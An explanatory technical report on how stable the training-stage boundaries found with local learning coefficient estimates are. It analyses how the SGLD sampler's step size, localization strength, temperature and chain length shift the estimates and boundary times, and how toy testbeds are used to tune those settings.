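# How stable are training-stage boundaries when the detector's settings were tuned on toy models?

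## What is a stage detector, and what settings does it have?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss, the network's average error, on a batch of examples. Researchers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. Progress between checkpoints is often uneven. A network's internal organisation and behaviour can change together within a short stretch of training, so several lines of research describe training as a succession of stages. A stage detector is a procedure that takes the checkpoints of one training run and returns the stage boundaries, the steps at which one stage ends and the next begins.

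A detector's settings are separate from the training settings, and researchers usually choose them on small models whose behaviour they already understand. Whether the boundary times still hold on a larger model or other data depends on what each setting does.

### A training run with five stages

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied a detector to a small language model. The model is a transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, with just two layers that contain only attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the current one. It has about 3 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on roughly 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a subset of the Pile, a large public text collection.

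At checkpoints throughout the run the team estimated a quantity called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Loosely, it measures how complex the network's current solution is. They placed boundaries where the curve of LLC against training time went flat, which gave four boundaries and five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
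| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of a token's position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Heads that continue patterns seen earlier in the text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The team found the changes in the last column without using the LLC and compared their timing with the boundaries. For LM1 they measured how closely the model's predictions matched simple counts of which token follows which in the training data. The match was best around step 900, within 0.3 nats (a unit of prediction error) of the best possible score. For LM2 they deleted the part of the model that encodes token positions. Before step 900 this barely changed the loss, but afterwards the loss with and without it diverged. For LM3 and LM4 they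 scored individual attention heads on random token sequences. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the token just before the current one. During LM4 two second-layer heads began to attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. These "induction heads" let the model predict that whatever followed the token last time will follow it again. For example, the name "Dursley", which the model receives as three tokens, becomes easier to predict once it has appeared in the text.

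The match is approximate, partly because measurements are noisy and partly because the "true" time of a change depends on how the change is defined, even in a tiny language model. The heads that later make up the induction mechanism start using shared internal channels near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns change. One researcher could date the formation of the mechanism to step 900 and another to step 8,500, depending on which sign they used. Hoogland and colleagues also don't claim that their stages cover everything that happened during the run.

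### The local learning coefficient

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter values produce the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the quantity through volume. Take a point w₀ in parameter space that is a local minimum of the loss, so that no nearby point does better. Allow the loss to rise above its value at w₀ by at most a small tolerance δ, and measure the volume V(δ) of nearby parameters that satisfy this condition. As δ shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it follows a power law:

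V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. The general formula also has a logarithmic factor, which grows much more slowly than any power and does not change λ. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, because there are many ways to move the parameters without raising the loss. Researchers call such a point degenerate. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the approximate number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small tolerance is halved.

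Hoogland and colleagues use three example loss functions to show how the exponent behaves. Each has three parameters and its minimum at the origin.

- **L = w₁² + w₂² + w₃².** To keep the loss below δ, each coordinate must stay within a range proportional to δ^(1/2). The volume is proportional to the product of the three ranges, δ^(3/2), so λ = 3/2.
- **L = w₁² + w₂².** The third parameter has no effect on the loss. Its range does not shrink at all, only two factors of δ^(1/2) remain, and λ = 1.
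- **L = w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴.** Here every parameter matters, but the loss is so flat along w₂ and w₃ that their ranges shrink only as δ^(1/4). The exponents add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4, so λ = 1 again.

If the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the volume falls by a factor of 1,000 for the purely quadratic loss and by a factor of 100 for the other two.

Multiplying any of the terms by a constant changes c but not λ, so the LLC does not measure how steep the valley around a minimum is. The more familiar "flatness" statistics do measure steepness, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They cannot distinguish a quartic direction from a completely flat one, because the second derivative at the origin is zero in both. Hoogland and colleagues also studied a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that learns to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. Two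 Hessian statistics, the trace and the largest eigenvalue, detected only one of the four boundaries found with the LLC. Because this comparison takes the LLC's boundaries as the reference, it shows that the choice of statistic matters a great deal, but not which statistic is right.

### Estimating it from a checkpoint

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues replace it with an average over random samples taken near the checkpoint:

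λ̂ = nβ · ( mean loss over the samples − loss at the checkpoint )

The samples come from a probability distribution over parameters w, centred on the checkpoint w₀:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² )

The distribution has two settings. The effective inverse temperature nβ weights the loss, so a larger value makes the distribution favour low-loss points more strongly. The localization strength γ penalises distance from the checkpoint, which keeps the samples nearby. If the region around the checkpoint is degenerate, most samples have a loss almost as low as the checkpoint's, so the gap and the estimate are both small.

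A one-parameter example shows why the formula multiplies the gap by nβ. Suppose L = a·w², with its minimum at zero, and there is no localization term. The samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβa). Their mean loss is a times that variance, or 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, whatever the value of a. The same calculation with L = a·w⁴ gives 1/4. These match the contributions of quadratic and quartic directions in the volume argument. The localization term reduces the contribution of low-curvature directions, which is one reason γ and nβ need to be chosen carefully.

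To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the checkpoint and repeats a short update:

change in w = (ε/2) · ( −nβ·∇L(w) + γ·(w₀ − w) ) + random noise of variance ε

The first term moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of data. The second pulls them back towards the checkpoint. The noise keeps them from settling at one point. The step size ε sets both how far the parameters move and how much noise is added. Each run of the sampler is a chain, and the estimate averages over several chains.

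β is the only quantity in the formula with a theoretically recommended value, 1/log n, where n is the number of training examples, but in practice it is also a setting. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that researchers have found other values more convenient because the sampler behaves better. Hoogland and colleagues replace n with the batch size m and set nβ = m/log m, which is 21.7 for their batches of 100.

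The LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is generally not one. Lower loss is available nearby, and a sampler that is too weakly localized will find it, which can make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training once the localization was strong enough. They regard the reason as an open theoretical problem and suggest that the estimator may in effect give the LLC of a different function that has an equilibrium at the current checkpoint. Until someone resolves this, an estimate at step 3,000 has no agreed true value to compare it with, so it is safer to treat it as an instrument reading than as an approximation to a known number.

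### From estimates to boundaries

A stage detector is a procedure with four steps, each of which has settings. The user chooses checkpoints and probe data, computes a statistic at each checkpoint, smooths the resulting curve, and applies a rule that turns the curve into a list of times.

| Link | Settings | Choice for the two-layer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Spacing | One saved every 10 steps; most analyses use every 100 |
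| Probe data | Source, amount, batch size | A million lines of text from the same filtered collection, separate from the training lines; batches of 100 |
| Statistic | Step size ε | 0.001 |
| | Localization strength γ | 100 |
| | Effective inverse temperature nβ | 21.7 |
| | Number of chains, steps per chain | 20 chains of 200 steps |
| | Random seed | The same at every checkpoint |
| Smoothing | Type of fit, strength | Gaussian process (a flexible curve fit), light smoothing |
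| Boundary rule | Time axis | Logarithm of the training step |
| | Tolerance | A small threshold below which a slope counts as zero |

Hoogland and colleagues say their stage boundaries are sensitive to four choices: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is measured against steps or log steps, and the tolerance. Once they fix these, they can identify stages automatically. The sampler settings are not on the list because they affect the curve itself, before the boundary rule is applied.

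A detector can also track the model's score on a fixed set of prompts instead of the LLC. It then has no sampler to tune, but the choice of prompts becomes a more important setting. The plateau rule can also be replaced with a changepoint method, which fits the curve in segments and adds a boundary only if that improves the fit by more than a chosen penalty.

Bayesian learning theory motivates the plateau rule. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter values and updates it as data arrive. Its belief concentrates in the region of parameter space with the lowest free energy, which after n examples is approximately n·L + λ·log n, where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is the LLC there. Suppose a simple region has loss L₁ and coefficient λ₁, and a more complex one has lower loss L₂ and higher coefficient λ₂. The learner favors the simple region while data are scarce. Because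 n grows faster than log n, n·(L₁ − L₂) eventually exceeds (λ₂ − λ₁)·log n, and belief then moves quickly to the complex region. The LLC therefore rises from one level to another, with a flat stretch on either side.

Hoogland and colleagues apply this to ordinary training as an analogy and say the connection is not yet understood. The analogy fits LM1 and LM2, where the loss falls and the LLC rises. It fits LM3 poorly because both quantities fall there, and an ideal Bayesian learner would not have concentrated on the earlier region, where both were higher.

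### Three ways to be wrong

A detector's output can contain three kinds of error, which call for different remedies. A *wrong value* is an estimate at some checkpoint that differs from the true LLC. A *wrong curve shape* means that the estimates rise, fall or level off where the true curve does not. A *wrong boundary time* means that a boundary is too early, too late, missing or spurious.

A detector can return badly wrong values and still place the stage boundaries at the right times. Suppose the sampler gives half the true LLC at every checkpoint. The curve's slope is then halved everywhere but is still zero at the same checkpoints, so the peaks and troughs don't move. Any other distortion that preserves order also leaves them in place, provided it is the same at every checkpoint.

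Consistent seeding relies on a similar idea. Hoogland and colleagues restart the sampler from the same random seed at each checkpoint, so every estimate uses the same sequence of noise. This doesn't make individual values more accurate, but any error the checkpoints share cancels when the slope is computed. In their comparison, the curve became smoother and kept its overall shape.

This protection doesn't cover every boundary in the stage table. The boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 are a peak and a trough in the LLC, which no rescaling of the whole curve can remove. Judging by the net changes on either side, the boundaries at 900 and 17,000 each separate two rises. The slope there comes close to zero without changing sign, so these points count as boundaries only because of the tolerance. If the sampler halves every LLC value while the tolerance stays the same, slopes that were too steep to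 qualify may now pass, and new boundaries can appear. If it doubles every value, the boundary at 900 may disappear.

Errors that vary between checkpoints are worse than uniform ones, and here a varying error of 3% would do more damage than a uniform twofold error. The peak and the trough depend on a fall of 1.57 in the LLC, which is under 3% of its total rise of about 58 over the run. If the estimates drifted upward by slightly more than 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the fall would disappear, and so would both boundaries.

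Such drift is a realistic worry, because the same sampler settings must be used for the whole run while the network changes. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work well at the end of training can produce divergent estimates earlier. Some failures are obvious, such as exploding estimates, but *From Global to Local* (2025), which tracked LLC estimates for individual attention heads over training, reports that standard SGLD can also return plausible but inaccurate results with no obvious warning sign.

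Hoogland and colleagues also checked how their choice of loss affects the complexity estimates. Their training loss uses overlapping stretches of the same sequence, which strictly speaking violates the theory's assumptions, so for the regression transformer they compared it with a loss that satisfies them. Both losses put the selected checkpoints in the same order of complexity, and the values nearly agreed except at the last checkpoint, where the training loss gave a higher one. The matching order is reassuring for detecting peaks and troughs, but a discrepancy at one checkpoint and not at its neighbours changes the slope between them, which the plateau rule depends on.

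Correct estimates can also give wrong boundary times. With perfect estimates every 100 steps, the boundary at step 900 is uncertain by about a tenth of its value, and the boundary at step 17,000 by less than one percent. It therefore matters whether we state the timing error, the distance between a detected boundary and the known time of the change, in steps or in log steps. Smoothing can also shift a boundary or merge two nearby ones, even when the estimates are correct.

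### Why researchers tune on toy models

Measuring any of these errors requires knowing the right answer, which is rare for the LLC because exact coefficients are hard to derive. The most realistic networks with known exact coefficients are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear steps in between. The general formula for them dates only from 2024. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement with theory, both at exact minima and at the approximate ones that ordinary training reaches. Although these networks can be large, they are toys in what they compute, because the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix.

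The same team had no true values for ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They wrote that the estimates there "cannot be calibrated" and compared them only with one another, across training runs that differed in a single factor such as the learning rate. Even this comparison assumes that the sampler's errors are similar from run to run.

The other reason to tune on small models is computing time. For the two-layer language model, the sampler takes 4,000 steps at each checkpoint, and estimating the LLC across all checkpoints took around 200 GPU-hours, compared with about 6 GPU-hours to train the model. Using fewer chains cut later runs to about 2 hours each on Google's TPU chips. Still, searching a dozen combinations of ε, γ and nβ at the original precision would have taken several hundred times as much computing time as training the model. The same search takes little computing time on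 a small testbed.

A testbed can only check quantities whose true values are known. Deep linear networks have a known LLC at a minimum, so they can test whether a sampler's LLC estimates are correct. Testing boundary times requires a model in which the time of the change is known independently, such as the small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) that Hoogland and colleagues cite from Chen and colleagues (2023). Those networks jump from one way of encoding their input to another during training, and the estimated LLC changes suddenly at the jumps. Passing the linear-network test shows that a sampler is accurate at the end of training on a linear network, but the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 depend on its errors staying constant across two thousand steps in the middle of training, in a network with attention heads.

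## How do step size, localization and temperature change a learning-coefficient estimate?

The step size ε, the localization strength γ and the effective inverse temperature nβ all affect the estimate through the SGLD update. Applying this update to the simplest possible loss shows how much each setting changes the estimate and by how many training steps it can move a boundary.

### The update

Pseudocode in *From Global to Local* gives the update as

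Δw = −(ε/2) · ( nβ·g + γ·(w − w₀) ) + √ε · η

Here g is the loss gradient averaged over a batch of m examples, and η is fresh standard normal noise for each parameter. Halving ε halves the drift but reduces the noise only by a factor of about 1.4.

Anyone copying this formula from a paper should check the signs. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a version of the paper on the two-layer language model, gives it with a plus sign before the loss gradient and a pull of +(γ/2)·(w − w₀). A sampler that followed this would climb the loss and move away from the checkpoint. It could not have produced the stable estimates the paper reports, so the signs are almost certainly typos. A second form later in the paper has the right sign on the pull but the wrong one on the gradient.

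The extra factor of ½ is harder to dismiss because the paper gives two values of γ for this model, 100 in the text and 200 in a table of settings. A γ of 200 with the extra ½ would act exactly like 100 without it, which may explain the discrepancy. The numbers below assume the standard update with γ = 100. If γ was 200 in that update, the curvature threshold doubles from 4.6 to 9.2.

### One direction, worked in full

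The calculation in this subsection is the report's own and uses a single parameter w, with loss L = hw²/2 and a checkpoint at the minimum, w = 0. The curvature h is the second derivative of the loss. For now, we assume that the batch gradient is exact, so g = hw, and we define P = nβh + γ.

With infinitely small steps, the samples follow the density exp(−Pw²/2), a normal distribution with variance 1/P. Their mean loss is h/(2P), and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

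λ̂ = nβh / (2P) = ½ · h / (h + γ/nβ)

The true contribution of a quadratic direction is ½, so localization always lowers it.

Real steps have a finite size. Substituting g = hw into the update gives

next w = (1 − εP/2) · w + √ε · η

The variance v of the samples stops changing when v = (1 − εP/2)²·v + ε. Solving gives v = 1/(P·(1 − εP/4)), so a finite step size ε multiplies the estimate by 1/(1 − εP/4).

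Two special cases confirm the formula. At εP = 2, the update discards the old position, so each sample is just noise with variance ε = 2/P. This is twice the correct variance, matching the formula's factor of 2. At εP = 4, each step flips w to −w and adds more noise, so the variance grows without limit and the estimate diverges.

With the two-layer language model's settings (ε = 0.001, γ = 100, nβ ≈ 21.7), directions of different curvature make the following contributions, all of which should be 0.5:

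| Curvature h | Infinitely small steps | Steps of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| 4.6 | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| 24.5 | 0.421 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.478 | 1.11 |
| 170 | 0.487 | 9.3 |
| 180 | 0.488 | diverges |

A network has many directions, and near a minimum the estimate is the sum of their contributions.

### The curvature threshold

The ratio γ/nβ is the curvature threshold. A direction with this curvature contributes ¼, half its full share. A direction with ten times this curvature contributes 0.45, and one with a tenth of it contributes 0.05. For the language model, the threshold is 100/21.7, or about 4.6.

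Very small contributions can still add up to a large total in a network with millions of parameters. Each direction with curvature h far below the threshold contributes about nβh/(2γ), so together these directions contribute about nβ/(2γ) times the sum of their curvatures. The sum of all the curvatures is the trace of the Hessian, one of the flatness statistics that the LLC is supposed to improve on. Similarly, Lau and colleagues note that averaging the loss over a Gaussian cloud around a minimum gives roughly half the cloud's variance times the trace. A strongly localized sampler produces nearly that cloud.

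The language model's estimate rose by about 58 during training. If the whole estimate was near 58 by then and every contribution to it was positive, at most about 230 of the model's 3 million directions could have been above the threshold. But an average curvature below 0.0002 per parameter would produce the whole 58 with no direction above the threshold, so the estimate could in principle have been tracking steepness.

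Some evidence against this reading comes from the other model, the regression transformer, where the listed settings put the threshold at 1. Hoogland and colleagues found that its LLC estimate kept rising after about step 20,000 while the Hessian statistics began to fall, so the estimate clearly depended on something besides the trace. They report no such comparison for the language model.

Localization suppresses quartic directions even more strongly. For L = a·w⁴, the true contribution is ¼. With γ = 100, the samples stay within about 0.1 of the checkpoint, where w⁴ is tiny, and the contribution for a = 1 is only about 0.006. To contribute half of its true value, the direction needs a coefficient of about 0.2·γ²/nβ, which is roughly 94 at this γ. Raising γ tenfold raises this threshold a hundredfold. The LLC's main advantage over the Hessian is that it can tell quartic directions from flat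 ones, and strong localization removes much of that advantage.

The threshold depends on the temperature as much as on γ, and a rule for setting the temperature can tie the threshold to something unrelated, such as GPU memory. Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = m/log m with m = 100, the largest batch that fit in memory. If 1,000 sequences had fit, the same rule would have given nβ ≈ 145 and, with γ unchanged, lowered the threshold from 4.6 to 0.69. Running the same experiment on a larger GPU can therefore change which directions the estimate includes.

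### How γ moves a boundary in time

When a new mechanism forms during training, it can increase the curvature in one direction. That direction starts to count toward the learning-coefficient estimate when its curvature passes γ/(nβ), so the training step at which the estimate registers the mechanism depends on γ and nβ.

If the curvature grows exponentially, as h₀·exp(kt), it reaches the threshold γ/(nβ) at t = (1/k)·ln(γ/(nβh₀)). A tenfold rise in γ delays the crossing by ln 10/k, or about 2.3/k. If the curvature doubles every 500 training steps, the delay is about 1,660 steps, which is most of the 2,000-step stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500. If the curvature instead grows in proportion to t, the crossing time is proportional to γ, so a tenfold rise in γ would move a crossing at step 900 to step 9,000. Quartic directions are delayed more because their threshold grows with γ². Under exponential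 growth, the same rise in γ delays them by about 4.6/k.

These delays depend on how gradually the curvature changes. If it jumps from 0.1 to 100 within a few training steps, every γ from about 2 to 2,000 puts the crossing inside the jump. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual than the sudden ones in small autoencoders. A test on a model that changes abruptly could therefore show boundaries that hardly move with γ, even though the same variation would move them by thousands of steps in a larger network.

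Raising γ makes rises in the curve come later and falls come earlier, because a sharpening direction crosses the higher threshold later and a flattening one drops below it sooner. A peak between a rise and a fall can move either way. If nearly all directions are far below the threshold throughout, γ only rescales the curve, and its peaks and troughs stay where they are. So boundaries that don't move when γ changes could still come from a sampler that mostly measures the trace.

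### Step size

In the table, localization lowers the contribution of shallow directions, and finite steps raise the contribution of steep ones. These two errors cancel where P² = 4γ/ε, which gives a curvature of about 24.5 at the language model's settings. An estimate may match the true value on a testbed because the errors in its many directions happen to cancel, and they would not cancel in a network with a different mix of curvatures.

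*From Global to Local* tests SGLD on deep linear networks, where the true local learning coefficient is known. It reports that on networks of about 10 million parameters, SGLD's average error came close to zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its estimates were diverging. The estimates were accurate at less degenerate minima but too low at the most degenerate ones, and increasing the step size mostly caused more numerical failures. SGLD uses the same step size in every direction, so the steepest directions limit how large it can be.

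RMSPropSGLD helps with this by dividing each parameter's step size by a running average of the size of its gradients, so parameters with steep loss take smaller steps. The smaller step scales the loss gradient and the localization pull equally, so in the quadratic calculation it changes the step error and the speed of exploration but not the curvature threshold. The method works only to the extent that the steep directions line up with individual parameters. On the linear networks, RMSPropSGLD was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD. It also began to rank the networks correctly by LLC at smaller step sizes than it needed for accurate values, and stage detection depends more on the ranking.

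A step size that is stable throughout a run can still distort the learning-coefficient curve. With the language model's settings, when a direction's curvature rises from 20 to 100, its contribution to the estimate rises from 0.47 to 1.11, although its true contribution stays at ½. Three such directions would add 1.9 to the estimate, more than the fall of 1.57 that defines the stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Computing the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint would show whether the run came near curvatures this high.

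### Chain length

The formulas so far assume that the sampler has run long enough to spread out fully. It starts exactly at the checkpoint, where the variance is zero, and after T steps the variance in a direction is about

(1/P) · ( 1 − exp(−εPT) )

In a completely flat direction, P equals γ. If εTγ is much larger than 1, the variance reaches 1/γ, so the localization strength determines how far the samples spread. If εTγ is much smaller than 1, the localization pull has had little time to act, so the variance is about εT and the length of the chain determines how local the estimate is.

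Published settings include values of εTγ (step size times number of steps times localization strength) both well above 1 and far below it. The language model's chains had 200 steps, so εTγ was 20, and γ limited the samples' spread to about 0.1 per parameter. In Lau and colleagues' experiments on deep linear networks, γ was 1 and εTγ was between 0.001 and 0.005. For their networks of about a million parameters, 50,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁸ let a flat direction spread by about 0.05, while γ alone would have allowed 1, so removing the localization term would have changed almost nothing.

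When the chain is this short, it sets its own curvature threshold. A direction reaches half its share of the estimate when ε·nβ·h·T is about 0.7, where h is the curvature and T is the chain length. For the million-parameter networks, this puts the threshold near 0.004, nearly 300 times the 0.000014 given by γ/nβ. Halving T doubles the chain's threshold, and shortening the chain tenfold delays a boundary as much as raising γ tenfold would. A researcher who shortens chains to make a larger model feasible may therefore move the boundaries without changing ε, γ or nβ.

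The sampler spreads more slowly along quartic directions than quadratic ones. At the million-parameter settings, it reaches its full spread along a direction with curvature 1 after a few hundred steps. With L = w⁴ it needs about 25,000 steps just to diffuse to its full width, and with L = 0.1·w⁴ it needs about 80,000, which is more than the whole chain. This may be part of why SGLD's estimates are too low at the most degenerate minima. It is also consistent with a warning from Lau and colleagues that a slow upward slope in the sampled loss can mean a significant underestimate, even when the curve looks almost flat.

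Including the early samples in the average adds a smaller error. Hoogland and colleagues list no burn-in, the early samples that users often discard, for the language model. Including these samples lowers the contribution of a flat direction by about 5% and that of a direction at the threshold by 2.5%. More chains would reduce the random scatter but not any of these biases.

### Batch noise and temperature

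A batch gradient is a noisy version of the true one, and SGLD adds that noise to its own. Let s² be the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, in the direction of interest. In the quadratic calculation, batch noise multiplies the sampler's variance, and so the estimate, by a further factor

1 + ε·(nβ)²·s² / (4m)

For the language model the added term is about 0.0012·s², so s² would have to be around 85 to raise a contribution by 10%.

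The temperature enters squared, which explains why Hoogland and colleagues gave up the theoretical value. With β = 1/log n and a million examples, nβ would be about 72,000, over 3,000 times their value. Keeping a curvature of 180 just at the edge of stability would require shrinking ε by about the same factor, so the exploration they get from 200 steps would take about 650,000. If the model's predictions match the data's true probabilities and each example is one independent prediction, s² equals h, and batch noise is nβ/m times as large as the step error. With batches of 100, that ratio is 0.2 under their rule and over 700 under the theoretical one. Hoogland and colleagues likewise say that a larger n forces a smaller ε, that the gradient term then swamps the injected noise, and that the sampler needs larger batches and longer chains.

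Experiments suggest that batch noise is often harmless at the batch sizes researchers use. Hoogland and colleagues found that changing the batch size within the range they tried barely changed the estimates for the regression transformer, whether they computed the loss on the same batch as the gradient or on a new one. On a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues found that SGLD, which uses minibatch gradients, was as accurate as a sampler that uses full-batch gradients.

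The deep linear networks are a weaker test of step size than they look, because their training targets came directly from the true network with no noise added. At the true parameters every example has zero error and zero gradient, so the gradient noise s² is zero at the checkpoint and grows only as the sampler moves away. On real text, different examples have different gradients even at a perfect minimum, so step sizes tuned on noiseless targets have not been tested with this noise at full strength.

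### Checkpoints that are not minima

In the middle of training the loss still slopes downhill at the checkpoint. Let G be the size of its gradient, and suppose the curvature in that direction is negligible. The sampler drifts downhill until the pull balances the slope, at a distance nβG/γ from the checkpoint. The loss there is lower by nβG²/γ, and multiplying by nβ gives a contribution to the estimate of

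−(nβG)² / γ

This is why such checkpoints need strong localization. With the language model's settings, the term is −4.7·G². With γ = 1 and a chain long enough to settle, it would be −470·G², and the estimate could easily be negative. A shorter chain also limits the drift but explores less. Localization does little in steep directions, because the sampler reaches the bottom anyway and the estimate falls by nβ times the resulting drop in loss.

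A gradient of size only 0.58, or an average loss only 0.07 lower at the sampled points, would lower the language model's estimate by 1.57, which is the entire fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The gradient is likely to be larger when the loss is falling quickly, so the error it causes may rise or fall at the same time as the network changes. Measuring the gradient at each checkpoint would show how large this error is and takes far less computation than estimating the LLC.

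A checkpoint may also lie near a saddle, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. For h = −|h|, P becomes γ − nβ|h|, which is positive only if |h| is below γ/(nβ). The curvature threshold is therefore also the limit on the downward curvature that the pull can hold. Raising γ raises this limit and helps keep the sampler from escaping, but it raises by the same amount the upward curvature that a direction needs to count for half. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a γ overwhelms the signal from the loss and makes the estimate insensitive to the local geometry.

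Theory does not yet settle how to make this trade, and it has gaps even at true minima. By Watanabe's theorem, the estimator's average approaches the true coefficient as the number of examples n grows, provided the samples stay inside a bounded region around a minimum. A Gaussian pull doesn't meet this condition, because it makes distant points unlikely but still possible. Lau and colleagues show that with such a pull the leading terms still contain a well-defined coefficient. They conjecture that it equals the LLC under certain conditions on γ, which they have not worked out. The quadratic calculation agrees with the conjecture. If β = 1/log n and γ is fixed, the threshold γ·log n/n falls to zero as n grows, so every direction with any curvature eventually counts in full. But under the rule nβ = m/log m, the threshold stays at 4.6 regardless of n.

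It is also unclear why the sampler behaves as well as it does. Known guarantees for SGLD require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. *From Global to Local* proves that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this, and cites results showing that the full-batch version of the algorithm diverges when the gradient grows faster. A sampler can still work locally, as the quartic loss shows. For L = w⁴ and the language model's settings, the update becomes unstable only beyond a distance of about 6.7 from the checkpoint, while typical samples lie within about 0.1. According to the paper, a central open question is what determines the region a chain explores, its "effective support". The quadratic calculation gives a partial answer for flat directions, where the smaller of 1/γ and εT sets the variance, but it doesn't cover how directions interact.

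All of these results concern minima. No theorem covers checkpoints on a slope.

One variant computes the gradient at the checkpoint and restricts the sampler to the plane perpendicular to it. The loss has no first-order slope along that plane, so the term −(nβG)²/γ disappears, and the estimate loses at most the contribution of one direction out of millions. Downward curvature within the plane remains, so the sampler may still need a strong pull toward the checkpoint. The method also depends on an accurate gradient direction. If noise in the gradient tilts the plane by 10 degrees, about 3% of the term remains, and at 30 degrees, 25% remains.

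Researchers have tried estimating the learning coefficient within a restricted plane on small networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. These networks first memorise their training examples and later switch to a general solution. The estimates changed at about the time of the switch, although they used only training data. The best results came from combining the restricted plane with a change of temperature, so it is uncertain how much the plane contributed by itself.

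## How are the sampler's settings chosen on small test models?

Researchers tune ε, γ and nβ on small models where they can check the sampler against theoretical results. For deep linear networks, they know the exact LLC at the end of training. For quadratic networks trained on modular addition, they have a formula for how the LLC should grow with network size. For the toy model of superposition, a small autoencoder, they know the exact LLC at a few of the points where training pauses.

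### What each testbed can check

Miki Aoyagi's 2024 formula gives the coefficient of a deep linear network from its layer widths and the rank of the matrix it computes. A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 units and 10 outputs has 200 parameters, but its output depends only on the 100 entries of the matrix it computes. The coefficient is 50, or ½ per entry, if that matrix has full rank, and 37.5 if it is zero. Lau and colleagues therefore varied rank as well as depth and width. They filled each weight matrix with random numbers and, half the time, reduced it to a random rank. *From Global to Local* later used deep linear networks to compare five samplers.

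The formula gives the smallest LLC among all the global minima, while the sampler measures the LLC at one of them. Lau and colleagues don't expect the two to differ much in linear networks, but they aren't certain. An estimate slightly above the formula's value could therefore be right.

Nonlinear networks with a known LLC are much rarer. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived a formula for networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. The network has one hidden layer of K units, each of which squares its input. A unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Multiplying the incoming weights by a constant and dividing the outgoing ones by its square changes nothing, so each unit adds 3p − 1 independent directions, and

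λ = K·(3p − 1)/2

For one of their networks, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, this gives 80,896, which is too high for the task. Addition modulo 53 has 2,809 possible inputs and the network has 53 outputs, so the loss depends on at most 148,877 numbers. Under the smoothness assumptions behind the formula, the LLC can be at most half of that, about 74,400. The formula counts every change to the network's quadratic functions, including changes that don't affect the output on any valid input.

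Cullen and colleagues call their formula a generic reference value and warn that the values for trained networks may be lower. They tested only whether the final estimate grows linearly with p and with K, and it did. A sampler that returned half the true value for every network would also pass this test.

Models trained on modular addition also switch late in training from memorised answers to a general solution, and the time of this switch is known independently of the sampler. Across 100 random seeds, the LLC estimate peaked before accuracy on unseen examples jumped, then fell as accuracy rose. An estimate of the Hessian's trace peaked and fell with it, and the two estimates diverged only after accuracy had levelled off. A sampler so strongly localized that it mostly measures the trace would therefore do about as well on this timing check.

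The toy model of superposition compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) works out many of its critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and at these points the arrows form regular polygons. For the simpler ones, the LLC is half the number of independent directions in which moving the parameters changes the loss. The model has 18 parameters, 12 for the arrows and 6 biases. At the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain and the LLC is 8.5. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also move without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives 7. The paper has no exact values for the squares, where the second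 derivatives depend on the direction of approach.

During ordinary training, the loss stays for a while at the value of one critical point and then drops to the value of another. Researchers can read the time of each drop from the loss and compare these times with the LLC curve.

### The acceptance test

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting, and they recommend checking it with an acceptance probability. Some samplers use this quantity to correct the errors that come from taking finite steps. For a proposed move from w to w′, it is

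a = min( 1, p(w′)·q(w | w′) / ( p(w)·q(w′ | w) ) )

Here p is the density the sampler is meant to follow, and q(w′ | w) is the density of proposing w′ from w. A correcting sampler moves to w′ with probability a and otherwise stays at w. The ratio is close to 1 when the steps are tiny and falls as they grow.

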